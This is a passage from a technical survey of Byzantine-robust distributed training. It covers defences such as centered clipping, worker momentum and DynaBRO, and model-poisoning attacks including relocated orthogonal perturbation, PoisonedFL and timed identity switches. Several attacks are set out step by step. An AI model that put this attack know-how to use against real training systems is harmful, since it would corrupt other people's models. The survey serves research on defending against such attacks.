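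If the reference is poor, the server can repeat the calculation, using each result as the next reference. Starting from 0 in the example, successive passes give 0.5, 0.93 and 1.12. Further passes approach about 1.23 because the two Byzantine workers keep pulling the result in the same direction. The same drift can occur over successive rounds if the gradients barely change, since each update becomes the reference for the next. Attackers can also target the reference point.

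### What the guarantee covers

Theorem IV of Karimireddy and colleagues covers δ up to 0.1. After l passes from a starting point v₀, the result satisfies

E‖F − m̄‖² ≤ 3 · (9.7δ)^l · E‖v₀ − m̄‖² + 4000δρ²

where m̄ is the average of the honest vectors. The first term is the effect of a poor starting point. At δ = 0.01 it shrinks about tenfold with each pass, but at δ = 0.1 it shrinks by only 3 per cent.

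The constant 4,000 is too large for the bound to be directly useful in practice. At δ = 0.1, the second term allows a squared error of 400ρ², while a server that picked one honest worker's vector would have an expected squared error of at most ρ². The bound is better than that only when fewer than one worker in 4,000 is Byzantine. It is valuable because it shows that the error is proportional to δ and shrinks to zero as the honest vectors get closer together. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. The related clipping rule analysed by Gaucher and colleagues has a κ of about 0.29 at δ = 0.1, whereas a c of 4,000 corresponds to a κ of 800.

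Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that a single pass is enough if the expected squared distance between the reference and the honest average is at most ρ², which is why they use the last update as the reference. The proof assumes that the reference is independent of the vectors being combined, but this assumption fails with worker momentum because the last update and the current vectors contain many of the same past gradients.

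For an arbitrary starting point, the proof splits the workers at random into two groups, using the first to find a good reference and the second for the final pass. The practical algorithm does not split the workers. Karimireddy and colleagues describe the split as a technicality and expect the simpler version to have a similar guarantee, but they leave the proof to future work.

### Results on CIFAR-10

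Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with 25 workers and mini-batches of 32 images. They compared centered clipping with Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, at β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99. The attacks were *A Little Is Enough*, inner product manipulation, relabelled images and bit flipping, which corrupts the gradients. They ran each experiment at least twice.

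Momentum improved nearly all the aggregation rules, especially against the two attacks from 2019. A momentum coefficient of β = 0.99 made training more stable. Centered clipping gave the best results in almost every case. Under the 2019 attacks, centered clipping with momentum was nearly as accurate as plain averaging without attackers.

The number of Byzantine workers is unclear. The main text gives 11 for inner product manipulation and 5 for the other attacks, but Appendix G gives 11 for every robust rule without distinguishing between attacks. The comparison run without attackers fits the appendix, since it used 14 workers, which is 25 minus 11. But according to the main text, inner product manipulation used 11 to make that attack stronger, which implies that the other attacks used fewer.

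In a further test without momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues varied the clipping radius τ from 0.1 to 1,000 and the number of passes from one to five. Accuracy stayed similar, which they take as evidence that the rule needs little tuning. But a radius of 1,000 probably leaves most ordinary gradients unclipped, making the rule close to plain averaging. Accuracy may therefore have stayed similar partly because plain averaging also withstands some of the attacks.

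They kept τ at 100 for the traditional form of momentum, which is equivalent to using a radius of 100(1 − β) when workers send true averages. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the equivalent radius ten times smaller. By their own formula, it should shrink only about 3.2 times, roughly as much as the standard deviation does.

They also compared centered clipping with SafeguardSGD, using ten workers, four of them Byzantine. The attackers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 100 million, starting in either round 1 or round 2,000. SafeguardSGD, which they ran without testing the current gradient, added these vectors to the model before removing the attackers, and the model never recovered. Centered clipping withstood the attack even without momentum.

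### Momentum with any robust rule

Theorem VI gives no guarantee for older rules such as the median and Krum. It requires a rule's error to vanish as δ approaches zero, but these rules can be biased even when every worker is honest. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) removed this requirement.

They require only what they call resilient averaging. For any group S of n − b vectors with average v̄, the output of the rule must satisfy

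‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two vectors in S)

for some constant λ. The later definition of κ-robustness has the same form but uses the average squared distance from v̄. Neither definition requires the error to vanish when there are few attackers. It has to vanish only when the honest vectors coincide, and worker momentum brings them together.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove one convergence theorem for distributed SGD with worker momentum and any resilient averaging rule. Convergence results for many existing defences follow as special cases, without the restrictive assumptions of the original analyses. A rule with a larger λ requires more averaging, and therefore more training rounds, to reach the same error.

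The result also explains why momentum helps even when there are no attackers. The median of skewed gradients differs from their mean by a fraction of their standard deviation. Averaging each worker's gradients before taking the median reduces the standard deviation and makes the distribution more symmetric, and both effects shrink this bias.

### Variance reduction and compressed messages

Workers can also reduce noise by occasionally computing an exact gradient on all their data. Byz-VR-MARINA, which Eduard Gorbunov and colleagues published in 2023, does this at random intervals. In the other rounds, workers send compressed estimates of how their gradients have changed. Exact gradients contain no mini-batch noise for attackers to hide in, and the number of rounds needed to reach a target error ε grows only as 1/ε. But each exact gradient requires a pass through the worker's entire dataset,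 which takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large.

Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum and Variance Reduction*, avoid these passes. In their method, Byz-DM21, each worker averages its gradients and then averages the averages:

vᵢ ← (1 − α)vᵢ + αgᵢ

uᵢ ← (1 − α)uᵢ + αvᵢ

The worker calculates the difference between uᵢ and the server's current copy of it, then sends only the largest entries of that difference (a tenth of the entries in the main experiments). The entries it leaves out remain in the difference and can be sent in a later round.

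Li and colleagues prove that the second average roughly halves the variance when α is small. At β = 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 16 per cent of the original, compared with 23 per cent for a single average. But the second average also doubles the delay. A single average with β = 0.95 has almost the same variance and delay as a double one with β = 0.9. The second average helps more clearly with compression, because uᵢ changes more smoothly and the compression error has less effect on the bound.

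Byz-DM21 needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Adding the correction from momentum-based variance reduction brings this down to 1/ε^(3/2).

Li and colleagues tested both versions on logistic regression with 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, and four attacks. Both converged faster than the rival methods. Byz-VR-MARINA also progressed quickly, but its loss fluctuated considerably under attack.

### Nesterov momentum at the server

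Some recent methods still apply momentum after the robust rule. In *Nesterov-Accelerated Robust Federated Learning Over Byzantine Adversaries*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) have workers send ordinary gradients and the server apply Nesterov momentum, a variant designed for faster convergence, to the combined result. They report that their method was faster and more accurate than existing methods in their experiments.

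Their method, Byrd-NAFL, keeps a memory of past updates but no record of which worker sent them. It is therefore permutation invariant with any of the robust rules they name, so the error floor from the impossibility proof applies. Their theorem has no such floor, because reducing the learning rate can make the remaining error as small as desired. The theorem avoids the floor by assuming that the robust rule's average output always points sufficiently close to the true gradient. Xu and colleagues cite Krum as a rule that satisfies this assumption, but Krum's guarantee holds only while the gradient is large relative to the noise.

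Their bound also contains a term that grows like 1/(1 − β)³, so a β very close to 1 requires a much smaller learning rate. With worker momentum, by contrast, a β close to 1 removes the floor.

### Private training

Differential privacy protects individual training examples by adding random noise to what each worker sends. This noise also makes Byzantine workers harder to detect. In 2026, Rustem Islamov and colleagues proposed a method that combines privacy with Byzantine robustness.

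Worker momentum can reduce the conflict. If each worker adds fresh privacy noise to its gradient before averaging it into its momentum, the averaging reduces that noise by the same factor as the mini-batch noise. For example, if the mini-batch noise has standard deviation σ and the privacy noise 3σ, the total is about 3.2σ, and momentum with β = 0.99 reduces it to 0.22σ. This is still about three times the spread that the same momentum would give without privacy noise.

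### Muon

Muon is an optimiser that has performed well in training language models. It treats each layer's momentum as a matrix and adjusts it so that the update is equally strong in all of the matrix's main directions. Malinovsky and colleagues combine it with worker momentum. The server first applies a robust rule to the workers' averages, then makes Muon's adjustment. Their theorem contains the same factor as the variance calculation above, √(α/(2 − α)), which equals √((1 − β)/(1 + β)).

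One experiment compared methods including Muon and ordinary SGD by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. The honest workers had very different data. All methods used worker momentum with β = 0.9 and a version of the geometric median that first averages vectors in pairs. When the Byzantine workers copied an honest worker, Muon reached 84.3 per cent accuracy and ordinary SGD reached 29.7 per cent.

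Most of this gap probably reflects faster training rather than better resistance to attack. Even without attackers, Muon reached 88.0 per cent in 500 rounds, while the other two optimisers in the test reached only 49.0 and 54.3 per cent. In a fairer test, Malinovsky and colleagues started Muon and a simpler method from the same partly trained model. Muon led by only 1.4 and 2.6 percentage points under two attacks.

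Another experiment used a language model with 38 million parameters, trained on short children's stories with seven honest workers and two Byzantine ones. When the Byzantine workers sent reversed gradients, the model's perplexity per byte (lower is better) stayed at about 1.88 with Muon but rose from 5.0 to 8.0 with SGD.

The experiments also suggest that β can be too high. The next table shows Muon's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that adapts during training.

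| β | Approximate rounds averaged (1/α) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73.4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 82.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 74.0 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 51.0 |

For a run of T rounds, the theory of Karimireddy and colleagues suggests averaging over roughly √T rounds, or about 22 for the 500 rounds here if constants are ignored, but the best setting averaged over only about three. The delay from a long average is harmful in a run this short. The honest workers also held different data, and averaging over time does not remove those differences.

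In another test, the attackers tried four candidate vectors on the geometric median before choosing which one to send. They chose the same way even when the server used plain averaging, so the attack was always aimed at the geometric median. Malinovsky and colleagues found that accuracy still fell further with plain averaging (from 88.7 to 10.0 per cent) than with the geometric median (from 88.1 to 36.5 per cent).

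## Attacks that use the defender's memory, 2022–2026

Centered clipping with worker momentum withstood the two attacks of 2019, but neither attack uses the server's memory. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Kerem Özfatura, Emre Özfatura and two colleagues showed that Byzantine workers can work out the server's reference point and place their false vectors around it.

### A reference point that every worker can compute

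Centered clipping measures each incoming vector from the previous update, v. The server never has to send v, because the workers can compute it from the models they receive:

v = (previous model − current model) / η

A Byzantine worker therefore needs only the last two models and the learning rate η, which the four researchers consider easy to guess.

Earlier attackers added their error e to the current honest average m̄, so their vector deviated from v by (m̄ − v) + e. If this deviation is longer than the clipping radius τ, the server shortens both parts in the same proportion. Suppose τ is 1, m̄ − v has length 3, and e has length 1 and is perpendicular to m̄ − v. The total deviation then has length √10, or about 3.16. Clipping reduces the error to 0.32 and the honest part to 0.95, so the Byzantine worker mostly helps training.

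If the worker sends v + e instead, its deviation is just e, which has length 1, so clipping leaves it intact. The error is now three times as large, and no honest part offsets it. The researchers argue that centered clipping had performed well partly because attackers were centering their attacks on the wrong point.

They also point out that clipping depends only on the length of a deviation, so attackers can choose any direction within the radius.

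### Relocated orthogonal perturbation

The relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP) attack places the false vector at v, the reference vector the defender keeps from the previous round, and adds an error at right angles to a target close to v. Inner product manipulation instead pushes directly against the honest average, so its vectors are easy to recognise by their angle.

A sideways error is less noticeable. The researchers measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With τ = 1 and β = 0.99, the false vectors had an average similarity of 0.27 to the last update, compared with 0.04 for the honest ones. A filter that removed vectors at unusual angles to the last update would have removed the honest ones first.

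The attackers start from the same vector in every round and remove the part parallel to the target. Under worker momentum the updates change slowly, so the errors keep pointing in nearly the same direction and add up. Reversing the sign of the shift in *A Little Is Enough* every other round showed that this accumulation matters, because training with the trimmed mean then converged normally.

The reference point v also carries error from one round to the next. Suppose 5 of 25 workers each add a sideways error of length τ, the clipping radius. After one round, v is off by 0.2τ. Honest workers pull it back, but the attackers place their next vectors around the displaced v, and the error settles at 0.25τ if clipping does not affect the honest vectors. If the honest vectors lie 10τ from v, the server keeps only a tenth of their correction, and the error grows to about 2.5τ. A smaller radius therefore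 limits both the attackers' push in each round and the honest workers' ability to undo it.

### Results

The main experiments used 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and results were averaged over five runs. The models were small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-100. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.99. In the experiments with unequal data, each worker had a different mix of image classes.

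| Rule | *A Little Is Enough*, equal data | ROP, equal data | *A Little Is Enough*, unequal data | ROP, unequal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping, τ = 1 | 84.6 | 48.9 | 60.8 | 26.4 |
| Centered clipping, τ = 0.1 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 33.7 | 18.2 |
| Geometric median | 72.3 | 52.6 | 37.2 | 32.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.9 | 65.9 | 56.0 | 49.3 |

On CIFAR-100, centered clipping with τ = 1 reached 19.2 per cent accuracy under ROP and 59.0 per cent under *A Little Is Enough*. On Fashion-MNIST with equal data, it reached 83.8 per cent under ROP and 90.7 per cent under *A Little Is Enough*.

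The paper's abstract gives the loss of accuracy as up to 33 per cent, which understates the largest losses in the text, 35 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 40 per cent on CIFAR-100. These figures are almost certainly percentage points. Relabelling images barely harmed centered clipping, which still reached 85.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. Under ROP, its accuracy was 37 and 42 points lower, close to the losses in the text, whereas the relative losses would be 43 and 69 per cent.

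Another experiment shows how much the attack gains from knowing the reference point. When the attackers placed the same kind of sideways error around the honest average, centered clipping reached 63.6 per cent accuracy at β = 0.9 and 59.3 at β = 0.99. When they placed it around the last update, accuracy fell to 46.2 and 49.3. Moving the error therefore accounts for 10 to 17 points, and more than half of the total loss comes from the error itself. *A Little Is Enough* has to shrink its shift as momentum brings the honest vectors closer together, but ROP's error always has length 1. Spread evenly over the roughly 270,000 parameters of ResNet-20, that is only about 0.002 per parameter, which may explain why the trimmed mean also fails to remove much of it.

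The attackers do not need to see any honest gradients. A version of the attack that used only the last update reduced accuracy to 40.1 per cent at β = 0.9 and 57.0 per cent at β = 0.99.

ROP did the most damage in 56 of 64 combinations of aggregation rule, number of workers and momentum. In a narrower comparison on CIFAR-10, with equal data and no momentum, *A Little Is Enough* did more damage than ROP to the geometric median and the trimmed mean.

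The smaller radius gave better protection when data were equal and β was 0.99. But it prevented convergence with unequal CIFAR-10 data and momentum, even without attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues had found that the radius made little difference, but only without momentum.

### Why the attack does not contradict the convergence theorem

Attackers can know the reference point without violating any assumption in Karimireddy and colleagues' proof for centered clipping. The proof allows Byzantine workers to send any vector and uses only the fact that clipping limits each vector's distance from the reference point to τ. Other conditions of their theorems do fail in the experiments.

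The proof covers Byzantine fractions up to 0.1, while the main experiments used 0.2. In its analysis of one clipping pass, the reference point's squared error is multiplied by at most

6.158δ(1 − δ) + 8δ²

before the server adds new error from the current vectors. This factor is 0.63 at δ = 0.1 but 1.31 at δ = 0.2, so at the higher fraction the proof can't guarantee that an error in the reference point will shrink.

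But the share of attackers is only part of the explanation. The next table shows centered clipping's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with equal data, τ = 1 and β = 0.99.

| Byzantine workers out of 25 | *A Little Is Enough* | ROP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7 | 85.1 |
| 2 | 86.8 | 79.6 |
| 3 | 85.9 | 65.9 |
| 5 | 84.6 | 48.9 |
| 8 | 75.2 | 40.3 |
| 12 | 40.0 | 25.0 |

Two Byzantine workers are within the permitted fraction, and ROP still cost about seven points.

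Keeping β constant during training is also consistent with the theorem, which fixes β after the first round. But the theorem ties β to the learning rate through α = 8Lη. With β = 0.99 and the experiments' initial learning rate of 0.1, this holds only if L is 0.0125, and the gradient of a neural network probably changes much faster than that. In the proof, the clipping radius depends on the spread of the honest vectors and the error of the reference point, but the experiments fixed it at 0.1 or 1. The theorem does not cover the tests with unequal data.

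Even if every condition held, the theorem's error bound would be too large to rule out these results. With two Byzantine workers out of 25, the proven constant c = 4,000 and the experiments' 6,250 rounds, the bound on the average squared gradient is more than 100σ². Reducing the bound to σ² would take nearly 80 million rounds. The theorem guarantees convergence in the long run, but not the high accuracy that centered clipping achieved in its first experiments.

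### Hiding the reference point

The four researchers also proposed a repair called sequential centered clipping, in which the reference point changes several times within each round:

1. The server sorts the workers by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the last update, then divides them into clusters.
2. It forms small buckets by drawing one worker at random from each cluster, and averages the vectors in each bucket.
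3. It clips the first bucket's average around the last update, uses the result as the reference point for the second bucket, and continues in this way.

With 25 workers and buckets of three, there are nine buckets. Attackers still know the first reference point but can't predict the later ones. If all five Byzantine workers send the same vector, they normally fall into the same cluster, so no bucket contains more than one of them.

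On CIFAR-10 with β = 0.9, the repaired rule came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. A variant that clips twice fully restored accuracy under ROP but did no better than ordinary centered clipping against the other attacks.

The repaired rule's computation still grows roughly in proportion to the number of workers, but the server has to compare individual vectors. This makes the rule hard to combine with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the workers' total. Karimireddy and colleagues had listed compatibility with secure aggregation as an advantage of centered clipping. The printed algorithm may also waste data, because if all the bucket averages lie within the clipping radius, each replaces the one before, and the final update is the average of the last bucket alone.

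Clustering works less well when the Byzantine vectors differ in their similarity to the last update, because several attackers can then end up in one bucket. The paper says this can happen under *A Little Is Enough*, and recommends momentum partly for this reason. The tests used ROP with its usual settings, aimed at the last update, so the good results do not show how well the repair would work against attackers who planned for the buckets.

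### Attackers that keep their own records

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) introduces PoisonedFL, an attack that requires no knowledge of the defence or of honest participants' data. The attackers choose at random whether to push each parameter up or down, and keep to that choice throughout training. They estimate the size of honest updates from successive versions of the model. If the model has not moved in the chosen directions over the last 50 rounds more often than chance would explain, they assume that the server is filtering out their updates and send smaller ones.

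This consistency helps against FLDetector, which flags participants whose updates do not follow from their own past ones. The experiments used 1,200 honest participants and 240 fake ones, and the server selected a tenth of them in each round. PoisonedFL raised the error rate under FLDetector from 4.7 to 90.0 per cent on MNIST and from 34.5 to 90.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. FLDetector was already vulnerable to Min-Max and Min-Sum, which did at least as much damage on both datasets, but those attackers could see every honest update.

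Xie, Fang and Gong then built a detector that looks for participants whose updates keep the same signs from round to round. They defeated it by having the attackers flip a small, random share of the signs each round, which weakened the attack only slightly.

Running totals such as SafeguardSGD's might be harder to evade. If the attackers flip a tenth of the signs at random, four fifths of the drift remains and keeps adding up. But a participant selected in one round out of ten builds up a record slowly, and an honest participant with unusual data also drifts. The PoisonedFL experiments tested eight defences, but not SafeguardSGD or worker momentum.

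*Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on training in which workers send momentum. The attack makes larger changes to a few sensitive parameters, which the attackers find with a method for pruning networks, and adds small, persistent errors elsewhere. The larger changes are meant to evade rules based on distance, and the small errors are meant to evade rules that check each coordinate. In tests on eight defences, including centered clipping, the attack reduced accuracy by up to 55 per cent with equal data. Attackers who used only their own gradients did about as much damage as those who knew the honest workers' gradients.

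*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) points out that if participants in a reputation system grade each other, attackers can also collude to raise one another's scores.

### Tests against attackers who know the defence

Researchers have tested several defences against attackers who knew how the defence worked, but they usually gave those attackers few choices. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tailored a reversed gradient to SafeguardSGD by adjusting the gradient's length. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) describes tests on worker momentum in which the attackers searched every round for the best strength of the two 2019 attacks. The attacks' formulas still fixed the direction. Malinovsky and colleagues let their attackers choose from only four vectors.

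Other papers assume a well-informed attacker in the theory but test a simpler one. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* assumes that Byzantine workers know the server's algorithm, but its simulated attackers only apply the two 2019 formulas to momentum. Li and colleagues assume that attackers know all the workers' data, but test their double-momentum method against the same two formulas, as well as reversed vectors and false labels. None of these tests included a search over the full range of vectors that the Byzantine model allows, so high accuracy in them does not rule out a stronger attack designed for the same defence.

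## When the Byzantine workers change, 2021–2026

Defences that use each worker's history depend on the Byzantine workers staying the same from round to round. A memoryless rule needs only a limit on how many workers are Byzantine in each round, even if they are different workers each time.

Suppose 5 of 25 workers shift their gradients by 0.3σ in each round. If they are always the same five, their long-run averages end up 0.3σ away from everyone else's. If the role rotates so that each worker is Byzantine a fifth of the time, every worker's average is off by the same 0.06σ, so comparing the averages does not help identify the Byzantine workers.

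Workers can switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour for ordinary reasons. Dorfman and colleagues mention intermittent hardware faults, software updates that open or close a security hole, and attackers who behave well for a while to avoid detection.

The registration that Karimireddy and colleagues suggested makes it harder for attackers to escape a bad record. It also limits fake accounts, which threaten memoryless rules too. If 5 attackers among 25 workers open 16 extra accounts, they control 21 of 41, a majority. But registration cannot stop someone from taking over a registered machine halfway through training. Open projects also have honest newcomers, whose running averages contain only a few gradients and are therefore nearly as noisy as a single gradient.

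### Timed switches against worker momentum

Dorfman and colleagues designed an attack on worker momentum that needs only one of three workers to be Byzantine at a time. When a worker becomes honest again, its running average still contains the false gradients from its Byzantine period. The attack makes each worker Byzantine again before that error has faded.

The attack divides training into cycles of 1/α rounds, about as far back as the running averages reach, and makes each worker Byzantine for a third of every cycle. Let v be the error that the attacker wants in the averages. With β = 0.99, a cycle lasts 100 rounds and works as follows:

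1. When a worker's turn begins, it adds one large error to its gradient, which brings the error in its average up to v. The first time, this takes an error of 100v if the average was clean.
2. For the rest of its 33 rounds, it adds v to each gradient, which keeps the error in its average at v.
3. The worker then follows the protocol for 67 rounds. The error shrinks by 1 per cent per round, to about 0.51v.
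4. At the start of the worker's next turn, a single error of about 49v brings its average back to v.

All three averages therefore have errors between 0.51v and v in the same direction. Ignoring noise, the median is off by at least 0.72v. No robust rule can correct this, because no clean vector is left to choose, and v can be as large as the attacker likes. For larger groups, the attacker divides the workers into three teams that take turns.

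The printed formula contains a mistake. After the first cycle, it gives the large opening error only to the first worker. The errors of the other two would then fall to about 0.23v, which still defeats the defence because v can be arbitrarily large.

The number of switches the attack needs depends on the length of the memory. The attack makes three switches per cycle of 1/α rounds, or 3αT in T rounds. The convergence theorem for worker momentum sets α proportional to 1/√T, so the attack needs on the order of √T switches. With α = 1/√T, that is 300 switches in 10,000 rounds, or 3,000 in a million. A longer memory reduces noise more but also preserves old errors for longer, so the attacker can switch less often.

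Dorfman and colleagues tested the attack on a bowl-shaped loss with two parameters, using 3,000 rounds and β = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.995. The stronger the attack, the higher the level at which the loss stopped falling. At β = 0.995, switches in only 45 rounds were enough to cause this. When one worker was Byzantine throughout, the final error did not depend on the strength of the attack in this way.

The attack relies on a recovered worker continuing to use its old average. The worker could delete that average and start again if the compromise were detected, but an undetected fault would not trigger a reset.

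### Shorter memories

Dorfman and colleagues propose DynaBRO, a method with a much shorter memory. The next table adds it to the earlier comparison of memory lengths, again ignoring constants.

| Method | Length of memory | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | T rounds | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) rounds | 316 | 5,623 |
| Worker momentum | √T rounds | 100 | 1,000 |
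| DynaBRO | log T gradients on average, all within one round | 13 | 20 |

ByzantineSGD is the least suited to changes in which workers are Byzantine. It never readmits a worker, so if each worker were at some point Byzantine for long enough to fail a test, none would be left. SafeguardSGD's resets allow for changes between windows, but Dorfman and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect workers to change only then.

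DynaBRO avoids records that last from one round to the next. Instead, each worker sometimes computes many gradients at the same parameters within a single round. Let F(k) be the output of a robust rule when each worker averages k gradients. A large k reduces noise but takes too much computation to use in every round. DynaBRO uses a technique called multi-level Monte Carlo to get the same result on average from mostly small batches:

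1. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Each honest worker computes 2^J gradients.
3. The server applies the robust rule to single gradients, to averages of half the batch and to averages of the whole batch. It combines the results into one update:

F(1) + 2^J · ( F(2^J) − F(2^(J−1)) )

If 2^J is greater than T, the server uses F(1) alone. Each value of J has probability 1/2^J, which cancels the factor 2^J in the formula. The average update is therefore

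F(1) + [F(2) − F(1)] + [F(4) − F(2)] + …

Every term cancels except the last, which is F(8,192) when T = 10,000, so the average update is as accurate as if every worker had used 8,192 gradients. Each worker computes only about 21 gradients per round on average. Half the rounds use J = 1, and J = 13 occurs about once in the run.

With a κ-robust rule, the bias of the update is at most 2σ√((κ + 1/n)/T), which shrinks to zero as T grows. The price is a variance that grows with log T. For non-convex losses, the average of E‖∇f(x)‖² is at most of order

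√( LΔσ²(κ + 1/n) · log T / T )

For rules whose κ is proportional to δ, this rate matches that of worker momentum except for the logarithm. However, both rates are measured in rounds, and DynaBRO computes more gradients per round than worker momentum does.

### Changes within a round

DynaBRO's guarantee is unaffected when workers change sides only between rounds, even if a different set is Byzantine every time. This does not contradict the theorem that no algorithm is guaranteed to converge when identities change in every round, because each worker supplies only one gradient per round in that theorem. DynaBRO requires identities to stay fixed for a longer round, in which each worker computes a whole batch of gradients.

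A single round can still take a long time. In the rare round with J = 13, each worker does as much computation as in 8,192 ordinary rounds, so a fault is most likely to begin then. A worker's behaviour can also change within a round if only some of its data is poisoned. One false gradient can spoil a worker's whole average, and if this happens to most workers, the server multiplies the resulting error by 2^J.

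The full version of DynaBRO therefore adds a fail-safe check. When identities are stable, F(2^J) and F(2^(J−1)) should be close together, with a distance of order

V · √( (2κ + 1/n) / 2^J )

apart from logarithmic factors. V is a hard limit on the error of an honest gradient, as in ByzantineSGD. If the two outputs are further apart than the check allows, the server discards the correction and uses F(1).

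With this check, if identities change midway through D of the T rounds, the bound gains a term of order V²(2κ + 1/n) · D/T. The method keeps its original rate as long as D is at most of order √(T/(2κ + 1/n)), ignoring logarithms and constants. For 10,000 rounds and 25 workers, with κ = 1/3, that limit is about 120 rounds. Beyond it, the error grows in proportion to D.

The constants make the bound much weaker than this suggests. In the same example, a single round with a change adds about 2.2V² to the bound in the printed theorem. The bound shows how the error scales in very long runs, but it cannot predict the outcome of a run of 10,000 rounds.

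Dorfman and colleagues also give a version that can be run without knowing δ or how quickly the gradient can change. It averages the vectors near a reference vector that is close to more than half of the others, and it sets the learning rate from the size of past updates. Its convergence rate depends on δ² + 1/n, which is the best possible under a hard limit on the noise, but it keeps that rate for fewer rounds in which the Byzantine workers change, of order √((δ² + 1/n)T). With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, that is about 28 rounds in 10,000. It is an open question whether a method must give up robustness to identity changes to adapt in this way.

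### Tests with changing workers

In the first test, Dorfman and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, and chose a new random set of Byzantine workers every K rounds. The Byzantine workers reversed their gradients, and the server used the trimmed mean. All methods used the same total number of gradient computations.

DynaBRO's accuracy was about the same whether the set of Byzantine workers never changed or changed every K rounds, for every K from 5 to 100. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed at K = 100, while momentum with β = 0.9 still performed well at K = 20 and slightly outperformed DynaBRO at K = 100. The researchers expected momentum to fail when K was close to 1/(1 − β), which is 100 rounds for β = 0.99 and 10 for β = 0.9.

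This test was unusually hard for momentum because 8 of the 17 workers were Byzantine at any moment. Two random sets of 8 contain about 12 different workers on average, so soon after a switch, most of the running averages contain false gradients. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, two sets would affect only about 9 workers, and it would take four sets to affect more than half. In a second MNIST test, with the *A Little Is Enough* attack and the geometric median, momentum with β = 0.9 performed reasonably well even at K = 5.

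The CIFAR-10 test used 25 workers, with inner product manipulation as the attack and the coordinate-wise median as the aggregation rule. In every round, each worker had a fixed chance of becoming Byzantine for a set number of rounds. At most 18 could be Byzantine at once, and they were sometimes in the majority. The third and fourth columns of the table are rough estimates that ignore this cap.

| Chance of turning Byzantine per round | Duration in rounds | Byzantine at any moment | Byzantine at some point in the last 10 rounds | Result |
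|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 4 | momentum (β = 0.9) slightly better than DynaBRO |
| 1% | 50 | 9 | 10 | DynaBRO much better |
| 5% | 10 | 9 | 15 | DynaBRO much better |

The fourth column suggests why momentum led in the first setting, a result Dorfman and colleagues call surprising. Only about 4 of the 25 running averages contained recent false gradients, so the median could tolerate them, and momentum did not have to use extra gradients for large batches. Results were similar when the cap was 12 workers, just under half.

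These experiments tested the method without its fail-safe check and with J limited to 7. The workers switched at random, and the attack with timed switches appeared only in the two-parameter example.

### Byzantine majorities by chance

In federated learning, the set of active workers changes even if the set of Byzantine workers does not. A server with thousands of clients (the usual name for workers in this setting) contacts only a few in each round, and most of those few may by chance be Byzantine. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* points out that, without further protection, one such round can destroy the whole training run.

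If 5 of 25 clients are Byzantine and each client has a 10 per cent chance of taking part in a round, Byzantine participants outnumber honest ones roughly once every 13 rounds. If each client has a 50 per cent chance, this happens about once every 2,200 rounds.

The risk remains in larger populations if the samples stay small. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, consider 200 clients, 15 per cent of them Byzantine, with a rule that tolerates a Byzantine share of less than a third. When each client takes part 2 per cent of the time, the Byzantine share reaches that limit in over 21 per cent of rounds. Many of these rounds are not disastrous, because one Byzantine client among three participants is enough to reach the limit. By the same method, Byzantine clients form a majority in about 3 per cent of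 rounds.

A small risk in each round becomes a near certainty over a long run. If each round has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad round in 300 is 95 per cent.

If clients decide for themselves when to take part, attackers can make up a much larger share of a round than they would under random sampling. Suppose 30 of 200 clients (15 per cent) are Byzantine and always available, while the honest clients are available 10 per cent of the time. An average round then has 17 honest participants and 30 Byzantine ones, so attackers make up 64 per cent of participants.

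A simple precaution is to wait for more participants. In a simulation with 3 per cent participation, Maric and Abbas had the server save updates until it had at least eight, which removed the spikes in error without slowing early training much. The protection is partial, because with exactly eight participants, Byzantine workers would still make up more than a third about 10 per cent of the time, though they would be a majority only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

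An earlier analysis by Deepesh Data and Suhas Diggavi (2021) avoided the problem by assuming that each round has at least three times as many participants as there are Byzantine clients in the whole population, according to Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023). With 100 Byzantine clients among 1,000, the server would have to contact at least 300 clients in every round.

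### Limiting the damage of a bad round

Malinovsky and colleagues proposed a method that can survive rounds in which every participant is Byzantine. Byz-VR-MARINA-PP adapts Byz-VR-MARINA, the method based on occasional exact gradients, to client sampling. The server keeps one running estimate g of the gradient. Each round has three steps:

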